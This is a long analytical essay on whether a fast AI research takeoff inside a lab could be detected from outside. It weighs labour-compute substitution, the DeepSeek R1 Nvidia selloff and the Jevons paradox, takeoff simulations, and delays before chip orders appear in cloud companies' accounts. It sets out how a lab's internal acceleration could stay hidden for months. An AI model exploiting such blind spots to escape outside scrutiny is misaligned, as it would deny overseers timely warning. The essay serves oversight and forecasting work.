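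Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative, and the arguments behind them are mostly informed guesses about how AI research works. Those arguments weaken the case for a hard limit, but they don't measure σ.

### Whether experiments have to be large

The disagreement depends less on σ than on how large a useful experiment has to be. If small experiments are enough, better software that halves the compute needed to train a small test model lets a lab test twice as many ideas on the same chips, so labor and experiments both grow without new hardware. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest model, the number a lab can run depends on its chips and on how large it makes that model.

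Davidson offers a historical argument against the need for large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress doesn't appear to have slowed. Growth in the number of researchers may have compensated, but if it did, that would count against a σ near zero, because near-perfect complements can't compensate for each other.

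A commenter on Davidson's post adds that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labor has grown by only three or four. The CES formula treats both inputs alike, so if σ were 0.7, extra compute should have stopped helping long ago for lack of people. Yet labs kept buying it and making progress. This is strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute, but it doesn't refute the frontier version, in which the size of a useful experiment grew along with the compute.

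A lab might also stop enlarging its models for a while. It could keep their capability fixed, train them with less compute, and use the freed compute for more experiments. Large experiments may have been essential when every lab was racing to build larger models, but a lab in the middle of a takeoff could change its strategy.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

There is direct evidence that small experiments can miss much of an algorithm's benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models and measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same performance. They compared modern transformers with older ones and with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design for language models before the transformer.

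Most individual improvements to the transformer since 2017 saved less than half the compute, and the savings were about the same at every size tested. But the savings from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew with the level of performance. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend continued to the training budgets of 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as a transformer without the later improvements.

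Gundlach and colleagues found another scale-dependent gain, from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. They estimate that it was worth 3.7-fold by 2023. Everything else they included contributed 2.6-fold. Combined with the earlier scale-dependent gain, these give a total of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, about half the 6,930-fold that Tadepalli quotes. The two scale-dependent gains make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale. For very small models, the total gain over the same period might have been only about 20-fold.

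Software progress can appear to continue even when nobody is discovering anything. If a lab keeps the same modern transformer design and trains a larger model each year, its algorithms appear to improve by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They don't improve at all relative to an ordinary transformer. The apparent progress comes from spending more on hardware.

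If future progress is similar, a software takeoff would need ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues add that a lab with limited compute might never recognize such an algorithm, because it could look mediocre, or even harmful, in small tests.

A lab could make its final training run several times larger without ordering more chips, because these runs take only a small share of research compute, but it would have to give up experiments. A lab that needed both large training runs and many experiments would quickly run short of chips, and its orders for more would be the clearest signal that this section's arguments support.

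However, the evidence for scale dependence relies heavily on extrapolation. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the fitted trends begin at about a millionth of the training compute of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their exact figures are sensitive to the estimated trend for LSTMs, which better tuning might improve. They also did not test training data, reinforcement learning, or innovations after 2023.

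The study also gives some support to the opposite view. Its evidence that transformers improve faster with scale comes from experiments on tiny models, which needed little compute. The transformer was already better at the smallest sizes, so a researcher with little compute would have chosen it, and would have seen signs from a few runs of different sizes that its advantage was growing. Automated researchers could run many such comparisons, but they would still miss an algorithm that performed worse in every small test.

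On balance, the evidence suggests that compute for experiments would not impose a hard limit in the first months of a takeoff. The evidence that software could improve several thousandfold on a fixed stock of chips is much weaker, because the largest known software gains depended on growing training runs.

### An experiment that could settle it

A lab could measure σ directly by varying labor and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random compute budgets, and also testing how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones.

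A lab could test whether automated research needs more chips by giving comparable teams the same kind of problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Some teams would get ten times as many automated researchers, some more experimental compute, some both, and some neither. The lab would then retest the best results in much larger training runs. Otherwise, it could mistake an improvement that works only in small models for real progress, or underestimate one that grows with scale.

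σ is easier to estimate from a large increase in labor than from a small one. With equal weights, doubling labor on fixed compute raises output by 33 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent at σ = 2, a gap that differences between teams could easily hide. A tenfold increase raises output 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5 and 4.3-fold at σ = 2, which would be much easier to detect.

This is a problem for the cheapest alternative Cunningham and colleagues propose, a survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Few managers could reliably tell a 33 percent gain from a 46 percent one. Their other suggestion, to vary AI labor instead of human labor, is more promising because many labs could run ten times as many agents for an experiment, while none could hire ten times as many experts.

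In METR's NanoGPT test, agents stopped finding improvements after spending a few thousand dollars. This doesn't show whether automated research needs more chips for experiments. The test's cost figures combine the compute that ran the agents with the compute that ran their experiments. The agents may have run out of good ideas, or they may have needed more trials to find them.

One experiment would also not be enough, because today's agents might waste compute that a more capable successor would use well. A lab would need to repeat the test with each new model to see whether the same experimental compute produced more. The large retests are also expensive. Ho and Whitfill note that testing an idea at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. They don't expect experiments to settle the whole debate about an intelligence explosion,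 and one reader of their essay would rather study which research tasks AI still can't do.

If a lab ran the full test and found that labor and compute were strong complements, it would have good reason to commit to new chip capacity before its research accelerated, and outsiders might see the purchase commitments before the takeoff began. If it found that they were strong substitutes, it could keep to its existing orders while its research sped up.

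## How DeepSeek-R1 and the Nvidia selloff tested whether efficiency cuts demand for chips

Demand for chips comes from customers using AI models as well as from labs' own experiments. Better software reduces the computing power needed for each answer a customer gets. In January 2025, investors had to decide within days whether this would mean fewer chip sales or more. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab affiliated with a hedge fund, had apparently matched some of the best American models at a small fraction of the cost. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

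### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek (2024) had published the cost a month earlier, on 27 December, in a technical report on V3, the language model from which it developed R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The main training run accounted for nearly all of those hours, using 2,048 chips for less than two months. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

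The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report stated that its cost figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs. If the final run used a similar share of research compute to final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (10 to 23 percent), DeepSeek spent between $25 million and $58 million on compute to develop V3, excluding salaries.

Even so, V3 was cheap to train. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites training cost estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. But the dollar figures exaggerate the gap in computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the Llama model, 11 times as many as V3 needed. Its estimated cost is 30 times V3's because the $170 million works out at about $5.50 per chip-hour, compared with DeepSeek's $2.

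Much of the saving came from a design that uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for training compute to V3's design and estimated about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. So DeepSeek's figure is plausible, and V3 followed the known relationship between model size, training data and compute.

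### From the release of R1 to the selloff

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so any company with enough chips could run it and compete on price.

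Share prices hardly reacted for several days. Taboga dates the main market reaction to between 24 and 27 January, after the first figures on R1's use and the first outside analyses had circulated. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026).

Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent that day, from $142.62 at Friday's close to $118.51 at Monday's. Athrappully (2025) puts the loss in market value at $593.7 billion, more than double the previous one-day record for any company. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure.

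Shares of companies that buy AI chips did much better than shares of companies that sell them. An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1 percent, but Microsoft lost only 2.1 percent, Amazon barely moved and Meta gained 1.9 percent. This suggests that investors expected AI to need less hardware, which would hurt Nvidia but save its customers money. If investors had lost faith in AI itself, shares of the chip buyers should have fallen further.

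Nvidia's shares rose nearly 6 percent in Frankfurt on Tuesday, according to Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* (2025), though they needed to rise 20 percent to recover Monday's loss. People on Wall Street thought the selloff was overdone, according to Confino's *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (2025).

### Fewer chips, or more use

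Pessimists about Nvidia reasoned that if the same model needed a tenth of the computing power, the world would need far fewer chips than analysts had forecast. Optimists replied that people would find so many new uses for cheaper AI that total demand for chips would rise. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

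Which side is right depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage rise in use when the price falls by one percent. Suppose software becomes k times as efficient and sellers pass on the whole saving:

```
Price of AI services:     falls to 1/k
Use of AI services:       rises by a factor of k^ε
Chips per unit of use:    fall to 1/k

Demand for chips:         k^ε · (1/k) = k^(ε−1)
```

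If ε is above 1, use grows faster than efficiency and demand for chips rises. If ε is below 1, demand falls. At exactly 1, customers spend the same amount on AI as before and get k times as much of it.

The formula assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they want at the current price. If the supply is fixed, the price of renting a chip adjusts instead. It changes by a factor of k^((ε−1)/ε) when chips are the only cost of providing AI and sellers compete. The table shows both cases for a tenfold gain in efficiency.

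| ε | Demand for chips, at an unchanged chip price | Chip rent, with a fixed supply of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50× | 0.37× |
| 1.0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 1.1 | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 1.3 | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| 2.0 | 10× | 3.2× |

People who disagree slightly about ε will therefore disagree widely about Nvidia's sales. Demand for its chips would halve if ε were 0.7 and double if it were 1.3.

The outcome also depends on how much of the saving sellers pass on to customers. If sellers respond to a tenfold saving by cutting prices only to about a third of their former level, use rises about 4.5-fold at an ε of 1.3. Each unit of use needs a tenth of the chips, so demand for chips falls by more than half, even though customers are quite sensitive to price.

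Prices can also fall by more than efficiency improves. R1 was 27 times cheaper than o1-preview, but some of that difference may have been OpenAI's profit margin. Suppose R1 needed only a fifth of the computing power. For customers who switched, a 27-fold price cut at an ε of 0.7 would raise use tenfold and double their demand for chips. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI cut its own prices twice within days. OpenAI is unlikely to have become much more efficient that quickly, so competition probably explains most of those cuts. A rise in chip demand after R1 could reflect thinner margins as well as the Jevons paradox.

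### How much of the fall was about efficiency

Besides the news about efficiency, R1 showed that a Chinese lab could compete with American ones. Its release also fell on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, as Alkhairi (2026) notes in a study of 11 large American technology companies. The study covers the ten days before and after the release, which include the new president's first announcements on trade.

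A later release helps separate the effect of efficiency from that of Chinese competition. Another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it was also close to the best American models. But K3 was not especially cheap to run. Taboga finds that running a standard set of tests on K3 cost 29 percent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.8 times as much as on Grok 4.5. If Chinese competition had been the main reason for the January 2025 selloff, K3's release should have hurt Nvidia's shares about as badly.

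| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese lab) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad market fell equally in both periods, but the losses after R1 were mostly at chip companies, while the largest losses after K3 were at rival Chinese labs, which now had another strong competitor at a similar price. This difference supports the view that R1's apparent efficiency was the main reason investors sold Nvidia.

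Taboga's figures don't establish how much of Nvidia's 17 percent loss was due to efficiency, because they are raw price changes rather than estimates of cause and effect. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Subtracting one Nvidia loss from the other therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of efficiency.

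Crowded positions could also have made the January fall larger. Nvidia had gained nearly $3 trillion in market value over three years, according to Fortune (2025). When many investors hold the same share, a modest change of opinion can cause a large fall if they try to sell at once. In that case, the 17 percent fall would overstate how much investors had lowered their forecasts of chip demand.

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) studies companies that use AI rather than those that supply it. After DeepSeek's release, the stocks of American companies with high exposure to generative AI returned 1.2 percent more than those of companies with low exposure, after adjusting for expected returns. The gain was larger for companies that had trouble raising money. Because the study compares American companies with each other, news that affected them all equally, such as a general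 tariff, should mostly cancel out.

One would expect those companies to start using AI when it becomes cheaper, which is how the Jevons paradox would begin. But investors could also have bought the shares simply because the companies would save money on AI they already used. The result shows that investors expected users to benefit from cheap AI, but not whether investors expected use to grow faster than efficiency.

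### Why later spending does not settle the question

The largest buyers did not cut their plans. On 24 January, the last trading day before the selloff, Meta had announced capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025. Alphabet told investors on 4 February to expect about $75 billion, and Amazon indicated about $100 billion two days later. Nvidia's shares fell again in April, when the United States announced broad tariffs, but reached a new record in June. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

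He calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand, and anyone who sold Nvidia in January expecting R1 to reduce its sales soon was wrong. But they don't show that R1 increased demand, because we don't know how much Nvidia would have sold without it.

Suppose R1 made AI ten times as efficient and Nvidia's revenue is a fair measure of chip demand. If revenue would otherwise have stayed at $44 billion, efficiency raised it 1.86-fold, which implies an ε of about 1.3. If revenue would otherwise have tripled, efficiency reduced it by more than a third, which implies an ε of about 0.8. The sales figures are therefore consistent with both the optimists' view that efficiency raises chip demand and the pessimists' view that it cuts demand.

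Revenue would probably have grown anyway. Meta's plan was already public, and OpenAI and its partners had just announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. Large data centers take more than a year to build, so companies had decided on much of their 2025 spending before R1.

Limited supply also hides changes in demand. If customers want 150 chips and factories can make only 100, demand can fall by a fifth and sales will stay at 100. Rents are more informative in such a market. In SemiAnalysis's survey, H100 contract rents began rising steeply only after October 2025, nine months after R1. The low rents before then are consistent with an ε below 1, but the arrival of Blackwell chips could also explain them.

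Reasoning models and coding agents would have increased demand for chips even if the price of a token had not changed, because they use far more tokens per task than earlier chatbots did and made AI useful for work it could not do before. R1 added to this demand as a cheap example of a model that uses more computing power to give better answers. Nvidia pointed to that feature when it praised R1 on the day of the selloff.

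### What usage data reveal about price elasticity

Direct estimates of ε are no more conclusive. *State of AI* (2026) gives the lowest, about 0.06, from a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. If ε were that low, a tenfold efficiency gain would cut chip demand by almost 90 percent.

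This compares models of different quality, so it can't measure how customers respond when the same model becomes cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about five times as much per token as a version of DeepSeek V3, but customers used it roughly twice as much. They presumably thought it was better, and would hardly have used it less at a lower price. The study makes no claim about cause and effect, but it describes some signs of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models that developers built into many products.

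Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run elasticities just above 1. They largely avoid the problem of quality by comparing companies that offer the same open model at different prices. But a customer who switches to a cheaper provider increases that provider's sales without adding to total use, so these elasticities are higher than the ε in the formula. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox has limited scope, at least in the short run.

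A third estimate, 1.42, supports the optimists. It comes from *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), which simulates a market where the price of AI falls by half. The paper presents this result as empirical confirmation of the Jevons paradox, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions.

Over a longer period, use has grown much more. By Taboga's estimates, weekly use on OpenRouter rose about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from the four leading American labs rose nearly 40-fold, even as their share of the total fell from 64 to 23 percent. Cheap models evidently added to total use instead of just replacing expensive ones. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and some of its growth must have come from developers who previously bought their tokens elsewhere.

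To estimate ε from this growth, we would need to know how far prices fell for the work customers wanted done. The price of a given level of model performance has fallen steeply, but newer models often use more tokens to complete a task, which offsets some of the saving. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined the price per completed task but did not establish whether it had risen or fallen. The available token counts dated from the summer of 2026, so the study also applied them to earlier months.

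The evidence is therefore compatible with an ε somewhat below 1 over a few months and above 1 over several years. Companies need time to find new uses for cheaper AI and reorganize work around it.

### Whether the lesson carries over to a takeoff

R1 was an unusually public efficiency gain. DeepSeek described its methods, published the weights and charged low prices, so customers benefited immediately. A lab in the middle of a takeoff might keep its efficiency gains secret. If it also kept its prices unchanged, those gains would give customers no reason to use more AI, and the Jevons paradox would not apply to them.

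The lab could then use the freed chips for research, as in the million-chip example. Serving customers would take fewer chips, but the lab's spending would not change. Outsiders would not see the fall in demand pessimists feared in 2025, or the rise optimists expected.

Even if the lab did cut prices, efficiency could improve too fast for customers to keep up. Use of OpenRouter grew by an average of 30 percent a month over the 18 months after R1. If a takeoff doubled efficiency every month and use kept growing at 30 percent, the number of chips needed to serve customers would fall by 35 percent a month. If ε were 0.3 in the first few months and 1.3 in the long run, a sudden tenfold gain in efficiency would first cut demand for chips to a fifth of its old level and eventually raise it to twice the old level. Long contracts would delay any fall in spending, but new orders from cloud companies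 could drop while AI progress was fastest.

This calculation models a takeoff as a fall in the price of AI services that people already use. A takeoff would probably also produce AI that could do new kinds of work, and customers might then want more of it at any given price. In a small example of how quickly this can happen, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing capacity. Demand can therefore rise quickly when a lab offers a much better product, but a cheaper version of a familiar one may take longer to attract new uses.

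Nvidia's fall also suggests that a takeoff might not make chip shares jump. The first news to leak might be that a lab could do the same work with far fewer chips, which is what investors believed about R1. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop for economists, concludes that financial markets are not pricing in imminent transformative AI. Investors who don't expect it would probably treat the news as an ordinary cost reduction and sell Nvidia, at least at first.

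The biggest difference is that in a takeoff, a lab would use much of the extra efficiency for its own research, so ε would depend on how it sets its compute budget. If it keeps spending the same amount on compute, ε is exactly 1. A tenfold gain then lets it run ten times as many experiments or automated researchers on the same chips, and outsiders see no change in its chip orders. If the lab finds that research has become much more productive, it may raise its budget, which would push ε above 1.

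DeepSeek offers some evidence that a lab known for needing few chips can still want more than it can get. Its chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. This fits the view that efficiency makes extra compute more attractive to researchers, although DeepSeek was also trying to catch up with rivals that had far more hardware. The export bans kept its demand from becoming legal orders for Nvidia's best chips, so outsiders would not have seen it in Nvidia's sales figures.

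## Whether spending data would arrive in time

Nvidia's shares fell a week after DeepSeek released R1 to the public. A lab in the middle of a takeoff might release nothing, and outsiders would have to wait until its decisions appeared in orders, deliveries and company accounts. That delay would matter little in a three-year takeoff but a great deal in a six-month one.

### How fast a takeoff could be

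Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after a lab has fully automated its research. They assume AI can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, so research labor rises 900-fold while the lab's compute stays fixed.

They measure the result in years of progress at the recent overall pace. They attribute half of that pace to better software and half to growing compute.

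| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT model. The probabilities apply only if a lab already has such a system, so they aren't estimates of how likely a takeoff is.

The 40 percent figure is the most troubling one for anyone who relies on quarterly accounts. A change in demand for chips on the first day of a quarter would not appear in published results until almost four months later.

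The simulation depends heavily on how much the automated researchers speed up software progress at the start. Five AI researchers in a survey thought automated researchers would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Their average estimate was 5, which corresponds to software progress 10 times as fast. A simple economic model gives 15 for software, because having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times faster multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, within a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

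By their measure, software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days. After that, the model uses this rule:

```
next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))
```

Here, doubling the number of parallel researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. At the median values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. The model also lowers r as software approaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden guess are 6 to 16 factors of ten away, so the acceleration eventually fades. Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump.

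This explains why their takeoff is much faster than the fixed-chip examples in which a thousandfold gain took 19 or 30 months. Those examples started with a doubling time of four months. At one doubling every 11 days, a thousandfold gain takes less than four months, even with the r of 1.2 that gave 30 months before. The comparison is loose because Davidson and Houlden also convert gains in capability into an equivalent number of extra AI copies. Still, whether outsiders would be warned in time probably depends more on the initial jump than on r.

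Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. Holding compute fixed makes their estimates too low if labs keep adding chips. Other assumptions could make them too high. For example, the lab in the model never stops to check that its systems are safe, although OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. The model also sets the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute at 1, and a takeoff would stall sooner if the true value were much lower.

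They also test a version in which AI takes over research gradually, and their main conclusion holds. But a gradual start would give outsiders more time, because research would speed up before the lab had automated all of it.

### From a lab's decision to a published figure

Suppose a lab asks a cloud company to supply 100,000 more chips. The order has to pass through several steps before it appears in the cloud company's capital spending.

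| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| The lab decides and signs a contract | Unpublished, perhaps days or weeks |
| The chips arrive | Roughly three to six months in the tight market of spring 2026 |
| The cloud company records capital spending | At delivery or payment, depending on the company; Microsoft also adds finance leases when they start |
| The quarter ends | Up to three months |
| The company reports its results | About three to four weeks |
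| The company files its detailed accounts | The same day, for Alphabet in October 2026 |

Altogether, the spending would become public between about four and ten months after the decision.

The wait for chips, estimated at three to six months, is the least certain delay. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's finding that customers had already booked all capacity due before August or September. Microsoft told investors in July that processors have shorter lead times than buildings but gave no figures.

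Reporting dates are much more predictable. Microsoft (2026) presented its results for the last quarter of 2025 on 28 January, 28 days after the quarter ended. It presented its next results on 29 April, the same day as Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Alphabet reported faster in the summer, when its chief executive, Pichai (2026), presented the June quarter's results on 22 July in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

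After delivery, the cloud company still has to install the chips. Microsoft cut the time this takes by nearly half in its largest regions over the year to June 2026. Faster installation lets the lab use the chips sooner but doesn't change when the purchase appears in the accounts.

Other indicators don't have to wait for the chips to arrive:

- Share prices and rental prices can move within a day.
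- Guidance and purchase commitments usually change once a quarter, when companies report.
- New data centers take years, so the number opening now reflects old decisions. Microsoft added 24 in the September quarter and 31 in the quarter before, according to Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, yet demand for its cloud services was growing throughout.

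A fall in demand would probably appear in spending sooner than a rise. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that if demand weakened, the company could slow its purchases of processors, which are its largest cost. Microsoft can slow purchases on its own, but to speed them up it needs a supplier with chips to spare.

### A takeoff that starts on 1 November 2026

Suppose a takeoff runs from 1 November 2026 to the end of April 2027, and software doubles every 11 days. That is the initial pace in Davidson and Houlden's median case, held constant here for simplicity. Microsoft and Alphabet publish their third-quarter results four days before the takeoff starts, so this is close to the worst starting date for an outsider tracking spending.

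If the companies keep to their usual schedule, the next results arrive as follows:

| Results published | Period covered | Software doublings since 1 November | Equivalent overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January (Microsoft) or early February (Alphabet) | October–December | about 8 | about 1 year |
| Late April | January–March | about 16 | about 2 years |
| Late July | April–June | takeoff already over | |

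The January and February results would cover only two months of the takeoff, and nearly all the chips in them would come from orders placed before it began. They should also show a large increase in spending that was already planned. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan, compared with $51.4 billion in the third. Microsoft needs to spend about $52 billion to reach its own forecast, compared with $45.2 billion. Even without a takeoff, the two companies together would spend 19 to 29 percent more than in the previous quarter. Alphabet's range is $10 billion wide, so an extra $5 billion of urgent orders would fit inside it.

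The forecasts they publish with those results could be more useful. Executives would have had three months to learn of the takeoff, and Alphabet has promised to give details of its 2027 spending then. But investors already expect a large increase, and some expect more than $300 billion. A forecast of $320 billion would surprise few of them, even if $20 billion of it were a response to the takeoff.

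The April results would be the first to cover a quarter entirely within the takeoff, but they would come out only a few days before it ended. Whether they included chips ordered in December would depend on the delivery time:

| Time from order to delivery | Chips ordered on 15 December arrive | First results that include them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | mid-February | late April |
| 4 months | mid-April | late July |
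| 6 months | mid-June | late July |
| 9 months | mid-September | late October |

The chips would have to arrive within three and a half months to count. A cloud company might manage this by taking another customer's delivery slot, but that customer would then get its chips later, so total industry spending might hardly change.

Microsoft has also given investors ordinary reasons to expect higher spending in early 2027. According to UDN, Hood attributed the increase to more processors, higher memory and storage prices, and rented capacity that suppliers had not delivered on time. Chips ordered because of the takeoff would arrive in the same months.

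The initial speed-up could be much smaller or larger than eightfold. If software progress only doubled in speed, the gain would just replace what growing compute used to contribute, so overall progress on fixed chips would be no faster than in recent years. If it sped up 32-fold, the January results would arrive after almost four years' worth of progress. But if the takeoff followed the slower example and lasted 30 months, an outsider would see about ten sets of quarterly results before it ended.

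### An ordinary quarter with a $5 billion surprise

Spending can differ from forecasts by billions of dollars without a takeoff. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, well below its own forecast of more than $50 billion and analysts' average forecast of $50.7 billion.

CNA reports that Microsoft blamed late deliveries rather than a change in its plans. Hood said the delays involved companies that rent out GPUs. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* therefore treats the accompanying $5 billion cut in Microsoft's 2026 forecast as mostly a change in timing.

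A shortfall of about 10 percent below forecast could easily hide a response to a takeoff. If Microsoft had bought an extra $4 billion of chips to fill a lab's rush order, its spending would have been $49.2 billion, and outsiders would still have seen a company slightly below its forecast.

Someone looking for a software-driven takeoff could also have misread Microsoft's results. Azure's revenue grew 48 percent while capital spending came in below plan, as we might expect if better software were replacing new chips. Microsoft's explanation, late deliveries, is more likely, and some outside evidence supports it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reported in November that IREN, another company that rents out AI computing, had moved a revenue target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027. That is consistent with late deliveries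 across the industry, though it doesn't prove that they caused Microsoft's shortfall.

Such news can also take months to reach the public. In that quarter, a delivery missed at the start of July would not have appeared in Microsoft's accounts until 28 October, 17 weeks later. Davidson and Houlden give a 40 percent chance that three years of AI progress would happen in about that time.

### What Alphabet's commitments can hide

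Purchase commitments avoid much of this delay because companies disclose them before the chips arrive. An order that Alphabet signed in mid-December would count towards its year-end total, which outsiders could see in early February. The chips might not appear in capital spending until the April or July results.

However, Alphabet's purchase commitments are so large that a new order would be hard to notice. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that they totaled $924.4 billion at the end of September and extend beyond 2031. They cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers. An urgent $20 billion order would increase the total by about 2 percent.

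A takeoff can also run on chips that a company ordered before anyone foresaw it. Suppose Alphabet ordered chips in 2025 for delivery in January 2027, intending to rent them to cloud customers. The takeoff starts in November 2026, and Alphabet gives the chips to DeepMind instead. When the chips arrive, Alphabet's purchase commitments fall and its capital spending rises, just as they would have if the chips had gone to cloud customers.

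CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that Microsoft favors "fungible" data center assets, which it can switch between its own products, outside customers and research. Labs that rent their compute can similarly switch it between uses. At the end of June, Microsoft's contracts with its business customers had an average duration of 2.3 years, so during a takeoff a lab could be using capacity it reserved well before anyone expected one.

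A lab's planned growth in compute could cover a large increase in research. If its compute triples each year, as Patel estimates, it grows by about 73 percent in six months. During a six-month takeoff, the lab could give all its new chips to automated researchers without changing its orders. It would have to order more only if it wanted its compute to grow faster than planned, and chips ordered after the takeoff began might arrive too late to help much.

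An increase in capital spending can also look like a response to the takeoff when it comes from an earlier commitment. If Microsoft had agreed to a large finance lease long before the takeoff and the lease began in February, its full value would enter Microsoft's capital spending at once. Alphabet's capital spending figure covers only cash purchases of property and equipment, so its $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet started would add capacity without a matching jump in that figure.

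Another $98.5 billion is backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Alphabet would have to pay if, for example, a tenant failed to. These commitments help other companies build capacity, but most of the spending would appear in those companies' accounts.

### Whether markets could move first

Some warning might come before the spending itself, because investors look ahead. If traders suspected a takeoff, they could bid up chip companies' shares immediately, and chip owners could demand higher rents before anyone placed a new order. Cloud companies could also raise their spending guidance months before the equipment arrived.

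Share prices react quickly once information is public. UDN reports that shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell about 5 percent within hours on the evening of 28 October. They fell on news of deliveries that had already been late in the previous quarter. The shares had been volatile for weeks, which UDN links to rising interest rates, so some investors may already have been worried about the companies. But many traders evidently didn't know about the delays until Microsoft announced them.

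Some prices could respond to a takeoff without any news from inside a lab. If the lab rented thousands of extra chips on the open market, it would push up rental prices even if nobody knew why it wanted them. This is the best case for an early warning, but it requires the lab to need outside chips immediately and rent them where others can see the price. Traders would also have to guess the cause of the increase, and one H100 index has already risen 63 percent in a month without a known takeoff.

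A new product could also alert them. If a lab released a model that did far more work than its predecessors, customers would notice, and investors could then raise their forecasts of demand for chips. But in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the lab uses its automated researchers internally, so customers might see nothing new for months.

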